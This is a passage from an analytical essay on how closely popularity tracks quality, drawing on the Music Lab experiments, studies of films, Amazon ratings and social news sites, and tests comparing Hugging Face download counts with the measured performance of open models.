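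### Turning the chart upside down

In the Music Lab experiments described so far, early leads arose by chance, and a song that got lucky might also have been good. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, created false leads. They let people download songs for a while and then, in two worlds, inverted the chart. The most popular of the 48 songs swapped positions and download counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. From then on, the site added real downloads to the false counts. A third world kept its true counts for comparison.

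The song originally ranked first regained its position, but the song originally ranked second did not. The rank correlation between the songs' appeal and their popularity was 0.82 in the unchanged world and only 0.40 and 0.45 in the inverted ones. There were also fewer downloads in the inverted worlds, 2,197 and 2,160 compared with 2,898 in the unchanged world. A simple explanation under the two-step model is that the false chart sent people to songs they turned out not to like.

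These results need some caution because songs were still changing rank when the experiment ended, so Salganik and Watts had to extrapolate the final ranks. The study also appears to share participants with Experiment 3, so the two aren't fully independent evidence.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the same data and drew a more optimistic conclusion. The inversion swapped the counts of 24 pairs of songs, and in 20 of them it gave the higher count to the less appealing song. In all 20 pairs, the more appealing song then gained on the other. The best song had the greatest disadvantage because it started at the bottom of a long page. Among the later half of participants, it still got more downloads than the song that had taken its place, with 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

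The two readings are less opposed than they look. Van de Rijt compares each song with the one it swapped places with, and many of these pairs differ widely in appeal. In his analysis, the second-best song counted as recovering if it beat just the second-worst, but to regain its old rank it had to overtake nearly every other song. Anyone using a chart to choose between several good songs needs the whole order to be right, and in the inverted worlds the order was still quite wrong when the experiment stopped.

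### When markets correct themselves

Van de Rijt proposes a test for whether a worse option's lead will last. Its share of new choices has to be at least as large as its share of all choices so far. Otherwise the new choices dilute its lead.

In his example, only 15% of people would choose the worse option if they couldn't see what others had done, but by accident 95% of the first group chose it. If people give equal weight to the crowd and to their own preferences, 55% of the next group will choose it, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the two groups are the same size, the overall share falls to 75%. Then 45% of the third group will choose it, and the share keeps falling with each later group.

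In this example, the worse option's share still falls back towards 15% eventually, even if people rely heavily on the crowd, as long as they give some fixed weight to their own preferences. With equal weights, the total number of choices has to grow about fivefold before the worse option loses its majority. If people give 90% of the weight to the crowd, the total has to grow about 3,900-fold. A market that eventually corrects itself can therefore still favour the worse option for the whole period in which the result matters to people.

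In practice, people seem to lean on the crowd much less than that. Van de Rijt went back to several earlier experiments and compared how popular the favoured option looked with how many people then chose it:

| Choice | Apparent support for the favoured option | Share who then chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the length of lines, with everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
| The same, with one other person right | 87.5% | 9% |
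| Guessing which of two urns a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| Signing a petition | 99% | 52% |
| Wine with vinegar in it, rated above the same wine without | 88% | 17% |

The first two rows are from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. The obvious mistake in those experiments would have died out quickly if people had kept joining the line of respondents, although psychologists usually cite the experiments to show how far people will go along with such a mistake. The third row is closer to an informational cascade, in which copying others is rational, but people still followed their own evidence too often for the cascade to sustain itself.

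Music Lab fits the same pattern. Van de Rijt split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and calculated each half's rank correlation with appeal. In Experiment 1, the average correlation over the eight worlds rose from 0.63 to 0.78. Downloads made without social influence would have given 0.79 in the later half, so the correction was nearly complete. In Experiment 2, which listed the most downloaded songs first, the correlation fell in one world, but the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66. That was still below the 0.75 that downloads made without social influence would have given.

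None of these experiments ran long enough to show a market fully correcting itself, so van de Rijt ran one that did. He recruited 5,068 people online and asked them to make seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two film stars running for president. A control group saw no counts, and 31% to 41% of them chose the less preferred option in each pair. Most of the other participants saw counts that began with a fake lead of about 93% for that option. About half of the first hundred people to see the fake lead followed it. By the end, the control group's preferred option had won all seven contests.

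The outcome changed when van de Rijt also made exposure depend on popularity. In this version, the site randomly linked each newcomer to two earlier participants and offered only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the site automatically recorded it as the newcomer's choice. When 93% of earlier participants had chosen the same option, the chance that the two differed was 2 × 0.93 × 0.07, so only about 13% of newcomers had a real choice. The less preferred option won two of the seven contests: the election and a choice between environmental ideas.

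If the worse option's share is *p*, and a fraction *c* of the people with a real choice pick it, its share of the next choices is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*c*. This is larger than *p* exactly when *c* is more than one half. So rationing exposure this way isn't enough alone to keep a worse option on top. The option must also win among the people who can choose. It did so in these two contests, with 54% and 55%, although only 40% and 31% of the control group had preferred it. The rationing kept the fake lead large for longer, which gave the counts more time to sway people.

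Van de Rijt concludes that when a bad option stays popular, we should first look for something that stops people from trying the alternatives, rather than blame a herd instinct. The experiments support this quite well for choices between two things that people can see side by side. They are less reassuring about a catalogue of thousands, where people will never come across most of the items, even though no one limits what they see on purpose.

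Results from field experiments are mixed. In *Field Experiments of Success-Breeds-Success Dynamics*, van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) gave random projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter no donations, one or four. Projects given four received about eight times as many further donations as those given none. They received only about twice as many as those given one, and that difference could have been due to chance. Projects given four were no more likely to reach their funding goals. So a first success seems to attract many more donations, while the next few add little.

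*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) draws a different point from the same study, noting that random successes multiplied later success by a factor that was mostly stable over time. An urn model predicts a stable advantage for projects of equal merit, since nothing closes the gap between them. The researchers had assigned the donations at random, so the projects were equal on average. Markets correct themselves only when people have a reason to prefer one option, so luck can leave a lasting gap in popularity between options of nearly equal merit.

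### Sorting by approval instead of popularity

If exposure is the main problem, a site could stop giving the best positions to the items that are already popular. In their experiment with science stories, Abeliuk and colleagues sorted some lists by estimated quality, which they measured by the approval rate once tried: the number of people who recommended a story divided by the number who opened it. They ran four worlds under each of four conditions, with about 100 people in each world:

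| Order of the stories | Popularity shown? | Average share of recommendations for the top story | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By estimated quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By estimated quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When the site sorted stories by popularity, a different one won in each of the four worlds, and two of the winners were among those with lower approval rates. When it sorted by estimated quality and showed the popularity counts, there were still big hits, but they were better stories. Only two stories ever won, with similar approval rates, and success was significantly more predictable (p < 0.01).

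Part of this predictability came from the experiment's design. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated quality from the readers in all sixteen worlds combined, so at any moment every quality-sorted list had the stories in the same order, which alone would make the worlds more alike. A real site has only one world to learn from, so its early estimates would be much noisier. With ten readers, a story that half of all readers would approve of will get 30% approval or less about one time in six.

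Van Hentenryck and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated their urn model with 50 songs and 400 runs. The song with the highest approval always got the most downloads when the list was ordered by quality, but results varied widely from run to run when it was ordered by popularity. The simulated site had each song's true approval rate from the start, an even bigger advantage.

A site can't sort items by approval without a count of the people who tried each one and rejected it. Music Lab had that information because it recorded listens separately from downloads. People usually download an AI model from a hub before trying it, so its download count is closer to Music Lab's count of listens than to its count of downloads. Blind votes avoid the problem because the site assigns the models people see.

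### When following the crowd helps

Popularity seems to be a source of error that good design can limit, but people also use it to avoid wasting time on things that others have tried and disliked. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) simulated a market to find out when this works.

Each item in the simulation has a quality between 0 and 1. In each round, someone chooses an item, either by consulting a popularity chart or by judging quality directly. People who judge directly pick better items more often, but not reliably. An item with a quality of 0.8 is only twice as likely to be chosen as one with 0.4. If everyone chooses this way, the average quality of the chosen items is about 0.67. If everyone uses the chart, it is about 0.5, no better than picking at random, because popularity then depends only on luck.

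Average quality was highest when about 40% of choices came from the chart and the chance of picking an item fell gradually down the list, with second place half as likely as first and third place a third as likely. The chart pools many imperfect judgments, so its top items are usually better than what one person would find alone. When the chance fell more steeply, chart users hardly looked past the first few items, so the order stopped changing early and average quality was lower.

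The chart helped people choose, but Nematzadeh and colleagues also found that any reliance on popularity made the final order by popularity a worse match for the order by quality, though only slightly when the reliance was mild. So the best amount of copying for a site's users is higher than the best amount for someone using the site's counts to measure quality.

In this simulation, people who consult the chart ignore quality, which is probably too pessimistic. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) describes an urn model in which popularity affects which items reach a user's shortlist, and the user then chooses among them by quality. A bad item that gets onto the shortlist by luck can therefore still lose to a better one. This two-step process is much closer to how Krumme and colleagues think people behaved in Music Lab.

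These models and experiments all start with a fixed set of items. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people also make new ones. They asked 1,008 people to choose one of up to twelve small black-and-white images, change between 1 and 24 of its pixels, and add the result to the collection for the next person. Each participant aimed to make an image that later participants would choose. In half of the 128 collections, people could see how often others had chosen each image.

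Seeing the counts made success more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.61 without them, and made the images in a collection more alike. Gautheron and colleagues estimated how people were choosing and found that choices based on popularity mostly replaced random ones, while choices based on the images themselves were about as common as before. This fits the idea that people look at the counts when they have no strong view.

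The counts also affected what people made. Participants who saw them changed fewer pixels and were less likely to turn an image into something new. Separate raters found their images from the first 48 of the 60 rounds less attractive and less creative than those from the other collections. In the last twelve rounds the gap shrank and may have reversed, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Gautheron and colleagues suggest that bold changes help while the images are poor and do more harm once they are good, so caution might have slowed progress at first but later protected the best images.

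## What quality means and how closely popularity follows it

Most of the experiments above compared popularity with what people chose, or approved of, when they couldn't see what others had chosen. Researchers who study real markets can rarely observe that, so they measure quality in other ways. How closely popularity seems to follow quality depends heavily on the measure they use.

### Four measures of quality

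Studies have used the word "quality" for at least four things:

- **Appeal** is an item's share of choices among people who can't see what others chose.
- **Users' ratings** are the scores people give to things they have tried, such as stars on Amazon.
- **Expert judgment** is the opinion of people with training or long experience, such as film critics.
- **Test performance** is how well an item does in a fixed procedure, such as running a battery until it dies.

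In 2006, Salganik and colleagues treated a song's appeal as its quality, but Salganik and Watts later warned that the two aren't necessarily the same. They wrote that a song's quality is notoriously hard to measure objectively, whereas the independent group's downloads show what a particular population already prefers.

Appeal in Music Lab also depended on more than the music, since a wonderful song with a dull title would have found few listeners.

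Van Hentenryck and colleagues avoid this problem by using "quality" to mean an item's approval rate, the share of people who approve of it after trying it. In Music Lab, the correlation across songs between approval rate and average star rating was 0.87 in Experiment 1 and 0.91 in Experiments 2 and 3. But the same people made both judgments within minutes of each other, so we shouldn't expect other measures of quality to agree this well with the approval rate.

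### The same songs with a different audience

A song's appeal can differ between large groups of listeners, so it doesn't seem to be a fixed property of the song. Salganik and Watts ran their experiment with two pools of participants, the mostly young Americans of Experiment 2 and the older, more international group of Experiment 3. The correlation between the songs' appeal in the two pools was only 0.37.

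Some of the disagreement is chance, since the average song had just 46 downloads in one independent group and 35 in the other. But tastes also differed. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by a singer called Dante, finished in the bottom half of the chart in six of the eight worlds of Experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of Experiment 3. The older listeners were harder to please, with lower approval rates for 46 of the 48 songs. The exceptions were "Life's Mystery" and another mellow song.

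One audience's chart may not predict another audience's exact shares. Salganik and Watts repeated their prediction exercise for the worlds of Experiment 3. Predictions based on the appeal measured in Experiment 3 itself had 38% less error than a guess of equal shares. Predictions based on the shares from a world in Experiment 2, which had a different audience, had 3% more error than that guess.

Neither audience was wrong about "Life's Mystery". The teenagers' choices are good evidence of which songs other teenagers will enjoy, but much weaker evidence of what a fifty-year-old will enjoy.

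### Critics and filmgoers

One way to measure quality is to ask experts. Holbrook and Addis (2007), in *Taste versus the Market*, compared critics' reviews with popularity for 219 films from 2000 and 192 from 2003. They took expert judgment from average scores on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and users' ratings from the film database IMDb. They measured popularity by the logarithm of the number of people who rated each film on IMDb in a later period. They also combined opening screens, US box office and video rentals into an index of market success.

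| Correlation between | Films of 2000 | Films of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' scores and users' ratings | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Critics' scores and number of votes | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Users' ratings and number of votes | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Critics' scores and market success | -0.29 | -0.31 |
| Number of votes and market success | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Critics' scores and number of votes, controlling for market success | 0.56 | 0.55 |

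Critics and ordinary viewers largely agreed about which films were good, but the good films weren't much more popular than the others. The correlation between critics' scores and the number of votes was 0.25, so the scores account for about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in votes.

The last row shows the result after Holbrook and Addis controlled for market success. They used the index to predict each film's critics' score and number of votes, then correlated the errors in the two predictions. The share of variation explained rose to about 30%. The original correlation was weak because two effects partly offset each other. Films that opened on many screens and sold many tickets collected a lot of votes, but critics tended to dislike them. Among films with similar market success, the better-reviewed ones got noticeably more votes.

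Holbrook and Addis conclude that ordinary consumers have better taste than earlier research suggested. This seems right for ratings, but it is a strange way to defend popularity as a measure of quality. Box office and rentals reflect popularity as well as marketing, so controlling for them removes much of what we wanted to explain. A fairer test would control only for the number of opening screens, which distributors choose before the public has seen the film. If we measure popularity by market success instead of votes, it correlates negatively with critics' scores.

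Marketing probably isn't the full explanation either. Holbrook and Addis describe an earlier study, by Holbrook, Lacher and LaTour, of 200 performances of the song "My Funny Valentine". Trained musicians judged the excellence of each performance, and students rated how much they enjoyed it. The correlation was about 0.37. When other students judged excellence instead, their correlation with the musicians was higher, at about 0.55. So people can apparently recognise that a performance is excellent without enjoying it much.

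### Amazon ratings and laboratory tests

Good performance is easier to define for a toaster or a printer. *Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared 344,157 Amazon ratings of 1,272 products with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. The products came from 120 categories in which most buyers share standards for what makes one product better than another. An early abstract of the paper gives 1,280 products in 121 categories.

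When two products were compared, the one with the higher average rating had the better test score only 57% of the time, according to CU Boulder (2016), where guessing would give 50%. If ratings and test scores both followed a normal curve, 57% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22. When the ratings differed by more than one star, the higher-rated product had the better test score about 65% of the time, according to The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*. Ratings also did not predict how well products kept their resale value, which should be higher for products that last.

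These are users' ratings, not popularity, and on Amazon the two may be largely unrelated. Powell and colleagues analyzed 15 million reviews of more than 350,000 products and found no relationship between a product's average rating and its number of reviews (Stanford News, 2017). Powell pointed out that better things might still become more popular, but a shopper can't tell this from the number of reviews.

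Ratings might differ from test results for several reasons. Few buyers leave a review (1.5% at one large retailer, according to The Conversation), and those who do are often delighted or angry. Reviewers may also have different standards. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *Research: How Top Reviewers Skew Online Ratings*, report that experienced buyers tend to choose better products and then rate them more strictly, so a better product can get a lower average rating.

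The effect of price is less clear. In six studies of items such as power banks and home projectors, Ying Zeng and colleagues found that people judged expensive products more harshly, and that readers of the ratings didn't allow for this. In CU Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025), Zeng describes a rating as a judgment of quality relative to price. But the early abstract of *Navigating by the Stars* reports the opposite on Amazon, where more expensive products got higher ratings than cheaper ones with the same test score. Perhaps expensive products have pleasant features that the tests don't measure, or a high price impresses people in some categories and annoys them in others.

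The marketing scholar Simonson questioned whether objective performance matters. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein replied in *Star wars* that it does. The answer surely depends on the product. Parents can't learn from daily use whether a car seat would protect their child in a crash, so they need test results. But a reviewer who loves how a pair of headphones sounds knows something that laboratory tests could easily miss.

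### Votes on Reddit and Hacker News

The most favourable evidence for popularity comes from two sites where people vote on links. For *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) collected data every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014 from Hacker News, a technology news site, and five large Reddit communities. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if the site showed every article to the same number of people and hid earlier votes. This is close to appeal, but Stoddard had to estimate it because there was no independent group.

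His method relies on articles moving up and down the page. If an article gets 20 votes in ten minutes near the top and another gets 5 further down, the difference could be due to position or quality. But by following many articles through many positions, he could estimate how much attention each position brings. In his model, the expected number of votes for article *i* in each ten-minute period is:

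exp(*p* + *qᵢ* + *b* × age + *c* × log(score))

Here *p* is the effect of the article's current position, *qᵢ* is its quality, and *b* and *c* measure how votes change with the article's age and displayed score. To check the method, Stoddard applied a similar model to the Music Lab worlds where people could see the counts. The model predicted the songs' relative success in the independent group very well.

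The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News. On Reddit it ranged from 0.54 in the world news community to 0.75 in a community for surprising facts. The same method gave 0.57 for Music Lab. Mediocre articles rarely became big hits, and few of the best articles ended up with low scores. The published version, *Popularity Dynamics and Intrinsic Quality in Reddit and Hacker News*, calls popularity a "relatively strong reflection" of quality.

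These correlations may be somewhat too high, because the same votes go into both an article's score and its estimated quality. A lucky burst of votes raises both. This can't be the main explanation, since the Music Lab figure is much lower than the one for Hacker News, but it makes small differences between the sites hard to interpret.

The bigger problem is that Stoddard had to leave out most articles. Users submitted about 5,000 to Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking, where they could collect enough votes for him to analyse. Luck affected the scores of even those articles. Among articles that entered the ranking with exactly three up-votes, within half an hour of submission, those that happened to start on the first page had a median final score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second, which few people visit.

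Some good material gets another chance. Stoddard cites a study by Gilbert, who found that people had submitted over half of Reddit's popular images at least once before, to little response. This suggests that many other images never got a fair chance. Stoddard concludes that popularity is a good guide to quality among articles that got a reasonable amount of attention, but he thinks it quite possible that hardly anyone has seen the best video on YouTube.

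### Why a correlation can look weak

The correlations above range from about -0.3 to 0.8. A low correlation might mean that people have bad taste or copy each other, but it could also have three more ordinary explanations.

The first is noise. Suppose we measured the same thing twice with fresh data. The correlation between the two results is the measure's reliability. If popularity has reliability *a* and the measure of quality has reliability *b*, then:

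observed correlation = true correlation × √(*ab*)

If two measures have a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation would be only 0.48. Noise probably explains part of the Amazon result, since many products have few ratings, and ratings correlated more strongly with test scores for products that had more of them. Noise explains very little of the result for films. Vote counts for the films of 2000 correlated at 0.98 with counts from an earlier period, and the critics' scores correlated at 0.89 with another set of professional reviews. Correcting for this much noise raises the correlation of 0.25 only to about 0.27.

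Another explanation is range restriction, which happens when a study includes only items that are already popular. Height matters a lot in basketball, but it matters much less among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. If *r* is the correlation among all items, and *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of popularity among the selected items divided by the spread among all items, the correlation among the selected items is:

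*ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 among all items and popularity follows a normal curve. Among the most popular 30%, *u* is about 0.51 and the correlation falls to 0.57. Among the ten most popular of 500 items, *u* is about 0.33 and the correlation falls to 0.41. These drops occur without any change in the items or the people, which is another reason not to make much of a correlation calculated from a site's top ten.

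Stoddard's correlation of 0.80 for Hacker News covers only the top 30% or so of articles. Correcting for range restriction might give a higher figure for all 5,000, but the formula assumes that the relationship is the same among the articles he left out. It probably isn't, because many of them disappeared before enough people had seen them to judge. If a lot of those articles were good, the correlation across all 5,000 could be lower than 0.80.

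The last explanation is that people want different things. *Beyond the Stars* (2025) models buyers who look at average ratings before choosing between two products. When one product is better for everyone, ratings help people find it, and they discourage purchases when quality is low. When two equally large groups want opposite things, ratings bring no overall benefit, because the average matches neither group's opinion.

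Suppose two groups are the same size, everyone judges perfectly by their own standards, and an item's popularity is the average of its quality for each group. If the two groups' standards correlate at *ρ*, popularity correlates with quality for either group at √((1 + *ρ*)/2). That correlation is 0.83 when *ρ* = 0.37, as for appeal in the two Music Lab pools. It falls to 0.71 if the groups' standards are unrelated, and if they are opposite, popularity doesn't track quality for either group.

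Popularity is a much worse guide to quality for small groups. If two groups' standards are unrelated and one group makes up 10% of users, popularity correlates at 0.99 with quality by the majority's standard and at 0.11 with quality by the minority's. A hospital choosing a language model from a hub used mostly by hobbyists could be in such a minority, as could a user whose needs differ from those of most Arena voters. Better data wouldn't help them, because popularity already tracks the majority's standard almost perfectly.

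### What a correlation implies at the top

People who use a leaderboard often care only about the item in first place. Suppose there are 500 items, roughly as many as in a test of sentiment models that the next section describes, and that popularity and quality both follow normal curves. On average, the highest of 500 values from a normal curve is 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. The expected quality of the most popular item is the correlation times this number:

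| Correlation | Chance that the more popular of two random items is better | Expected quality of the most popular item | Percentile of that quality | Likely range (about two thirds of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 59% | 0.82 standard deviations above average | 79th | 44th to 96th |
| 0.55 | 69% | 1.67 | 95th | 80th to 99th |
| 0.82 | 81% | 2.49 | Above the 99th | 97th to 99.9th |

After correcting for noise, the correlation between critics' scores and votes is about 0.27. At that level, the most popular item will probably be above average, but around 100 of the 500 items would be better than its expected quality. In the Music Lab world whose chart the researchers didn't invert, the rank correlation between appeal and popularity was 0.82. With a correlation that high, only about three items would be better than the most popular item's expected quality.

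The best of the 500 items is also expected to be 3.04 standard deviations above average, so the correlation is the fraction of the possible improvement that we get by choosing the most popular item instead of a random one. With a correlation of 0.27, we get 27% of it. That is well worth having if we would otherwise choose blindly, but we would do better by testing even ten items ourselves, because the best of ten random items is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, nearly twice as far as the most popular item.

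The calculation assumes that the relationship between popularity and quality is equally strong throughout the range, but it could easily be weaker at the top. Users may be good at avoiding items that don't work but bad at telling an excellent item from a good one. If so, an estimate based on the correlation across the whole catalogue would overstate the leader's quality.

The Music Lab correlation of 0.93 compares average ranks over eight worlds. An online commenter mistook it for the agreement between two single worlds, and inferred that the top song out of a million in one world would rank only about 35,000th in another.

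We can estimate the correlation between single worlds. If any two worlds correlate at *r*, and luck is independent in each, two averages over eight worlds correlate at 8*r* ÷ (1 + 7*r*). This equals 0.93 when *r* is about 0.62. The estimate is rough because it treats the two experiments as equally noisy, and success was probably less predictable in Experiment 2.

The commenter also converted the correlation to a rank incorrectly, which caused an error in the other direction. The method shrinks the song's rank towards the middle of the list, when it should shrink the song's score towards the average. The top score among a million songs is about 4.86 standard deviations above average, and multiplying that by the correlation of 0.62 gives about 3.0. A song with that score would rank around 1,300th in the other world. It would still be in the top 0.2%, but it would no longer be a song everyone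 had heard of.

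## Downloads and likes of open models

Open-weight models are a good test of how closely popularity follows quality, because their download and like counts are public and anyone can download the models and test them. Researchers have now tested hundreds. But a model hub's download count doesn't measure quite what its name suggests, which affects how we should read the results.

### What a download count records

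A model on Hugging Face is a folder that may hold dozens of files. To avoid inflating the totals, the site counts only requests for certain files, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. By default, these are small configuration files that software reads before loading a model. Each request counts as one download, even a HEAD request, which asks for information about a file without fetching it. Software can use HEAD requests to check whether its saved copy is out of date, so the count can rise without anyone downloading the model again.

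The site also doesn't merge repeated downloads of a model by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. For datasets, however, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*, it counts all the files that one user downloads within five minutes as a single download.

If an automatic test loads a model 200 times a day, it will add about 6,000 downloads a month. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, found that over 90% of models get at most 15 downloads a month, so a single test could lift a model above all of those.

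The download counter has also had more obvious faults. An early forum post by jodiak, in *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, described a private model that showed 11 downloads although its owner had never used it. The site's own demonstration service had been loading it. According to a reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, other models show no downloads although people use them, because their software never requests a file that the site counts as a download. In June 2026, someone who tracks the figures noticed that the all-time total for Qwen3.5-4B had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. Hugging Face's staff called this a known issue in the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026).

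For the most popular models, these faults probably matter less than the count's inclusion of requests from programs as well as people. Someone who writes a model's name into a program chooses it once, but the program may keep requesting it for years. This may be why OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, ranked second by downloads in the September 2025 snapshot although few people had liked it.

A high count may still reflect how easy a model is to use. *All models on Hugging Face, sorted by downloads* (Willison, 2023) suggested that this order was a reasonably good guide to which models are easiest to run on your own computer. Sayed and Schuldt also noticed that most of the top models in their snapshot were small, so trying them takes little computing power. Ease of use is part of how well a model serves people's purposes, but the tests described below don't measure it.

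### How people see the counts

In June 2026 the model list on Hugging Face had 2,977,069 entries, which visitors can sort by downloads, likes or "Trending". The formula for trending is probably not public, according to a reply in the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, but it clearly isn't based on total downloads alone. On one page of the trending list, a new model for finding text in images, with 287 downloads and 16 likes, was two places above Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had about a million downloads and 4,600 likes. The trending list therefore gives new models some exposure that they wouldn't get if visitors could sort only by downloads.

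A visitor who sorts models by downloads is in much the same position as a listener in Music Lab's second experiment, where showing songs in a sorted column made hits bigger. Music Lab's listeners could scroll to even the least popular song. The hub's far longer list showed 30 models to a page and ended at page 100, so a visitor who kept clicking could reach only about 3,000 models, or 0.1% of the total.

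Visitors can narrow the list by task, size or licence, which makes more models easy to find. Many people also reach a model from a paper or tutorial without seeing the list, and programs download models without using it. So the sorted list probably affects each download on a hub less than it did in Music Lab, but a model at the bottom is much less likely ever to be tried.

### A test of 500 sentiment models

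The most direct comparison of downloads with performance is *Model Hubs and Beyond*, by Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025). They searched Hugging Face in August 2024 for models that label a text as positive, negative or neutral, and found 1,207. They tested the 500 with the most downloads on English tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. They measured quality by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a model misses texts that belong under a label or puts the wrong ones there.

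They also sorted the texts by difficulty. They trained a standard language model, RoBERTa, on each dataset and tracked the probability it gave to the correct label during training. They called a text easy if that probability was consistently high, hard if it stayed low, and ambiguous if it kept changing.

Kadasi and colleagues tested each model twice, first as downloaded and then after fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples from the same dataset. The table gives the rank correlation between downloads and performance:

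| Texts | As downloaded | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, easy | 0.27 | -0.09 |
| Tweets, ambiguous | 0.24 | -0.15 |
| Tweets, hard | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Amazon reviews, easy | 0.26 | -0.13 |
| Amazon reviews, ambiguous | 0.24 | -0.14 |
| Amazon reviews, hard | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Financial news, easy | 0.20 | -0.07 |

The figures of 0.09, -0.09 and -0.07 could easily be due to chance. The financial dataset had too few ambiguous or hard sentences to test. Before fine-tuning, likes had slightly lower correlations than downloads on every set of texts, ranging from 0.07 to 0.19.

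To test the models on new material, the researchers also collected 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly about politics in South Asia and its neighbours, and had four students label them. The models' performance on these comments correlated at 0.27 with downloads and 0.14 with likes. The students agreed with each other only moderately, which would lower both correlations somewhat.

Download counts are slightly useful for choosing a sentiment model to use without fine-tuning. At a correlation of 0.27, the more downloaded of two models is better about 59% of the time. Download counts don't help in choosing a model to fine-tune, and a less popular one may even do slightly better.

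One reason fine-tuning turns the correlation negative may be that it trains every model on the same examples. About 55 of the 500 models were known to have been trained on one of these datasets already, and such a model loses its advantage once the others are trained on the same data. Kadasi and colleagues also used the training settings that worked best for RoBERTa for every model, which may have suited some popular models badly.

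I suspect the positive correlations on hard texts don't mean that popular models are better. If RoBERTa keeps giving the "correct" label a low probability, the label may be wrong. A model that has learned the task well will then give the sensible answer and be marked wrong, while one that guesses will be marked right a third of the time. Popular models could therefore do better on hard texts because they learned less from the fine-tuning, which would also explain why they do worse on easy ones.

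### Problems with the test

The first 100 models accounted for over 99.99% of the downloads of all 1,207. Kadasi and colleagues give this as a reason for stopping at 500, but it also means most of the models in their sample had hardly any downloads. If the 1,207 models had 50 million downloads in total, the last 1,107 would have had fewer than 5,000 between them, or under five each on average. The order of the models from 101st to 500th place would then depend on a few visitors or an automated script, and no measure of quality could correlate well with it.

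Range restriction would weaken the correlation in any case. Under the usual correction, a correlation of 0.44 among all 1,207 models would fall to 0.27 among the top 500. The correction is not very reliable here because downloads are very unevenly spread, but the correlation across the whole catalogue could well be higher than the figures in the table.

The study's main example of a popular but poor model is german-sentiment-bert, a model for German that was tested on English tweets. It ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by performance on the easy tweets, but people who downloaded it to classify German text may have chosen very well. Some of the other models were made for another language or a single subject, and including them also makes popularity look like a worse guide to quality. The correlations therefore measure how well downloads predict performance on English tweets, reviews and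 financial news, which not all users wanted to classify.

Kadasi and colleagues also report that about 88% of the models with a stated score did worse in the new tests, and say that the makers overstated their models' performance. That is too harsh, because most makers hadn't said which data they used. The researchers were therefore comparing scores from different datasets, and models usually do worse on unfamiliar material. Still, the results suggest that people who choose a model by its advertised score won't always get the performance they expect either.

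Kadasi and colleagues mention a rich-get-richer effect as an explanation for why downloads are so concentrated, but their data can't show this because they come from a single snapshot. Older models have had more time to be included in tutorials and programs. Small models run on more computers, and more companies can use models with permissive licences. These differences could produce a few very popular models and many with few downloads, even if nobody had ever seen a download count.

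### Good models that few people use

Kahana and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing only versions of the same model. They took four well-known models and tested over 2,000 versions that other people had fine-tuned and published. All the versions of a model are the same size and cost the same to run, so neither size nor cost can explain why people prefer one of them. The tests used 2,500 questions on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

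A version counted as a hidden gem if it was outside the top 1% by downloads, inside the top 1% by performance, and better than every version in the top 1% by downloads. Each of the four families had at least one. The most striking was a rarely downloaded version of Llama-3.1-8B that got 96.0% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 83.2% for the popular version. More than 90% of the gems had no documentation of what they were good at, so users had little chance of finding them.

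Kahana and colleagues conclude that users don't converge on the best models. That's right, but it is a demanding standard. Their results also show how much worse off people would be if they ignored popularity and picked at random. In the table, the official version is the best one released by the model's own maker, and these releases get most of the downloads. The last column gives the gain from choosing it instead of a random version, as a share of the gain from choosing the best version:

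| Family | Random version | Official version | Best version | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 77% |

Random choice is easy to beat, since many of the uploads are broken or poor. Still, in three of the four families, people who took the obvious choice got most of the available quality. The obvious choice was a bad one for Mistral-7B, the oldest of the four models, where on average 61 versions did better.

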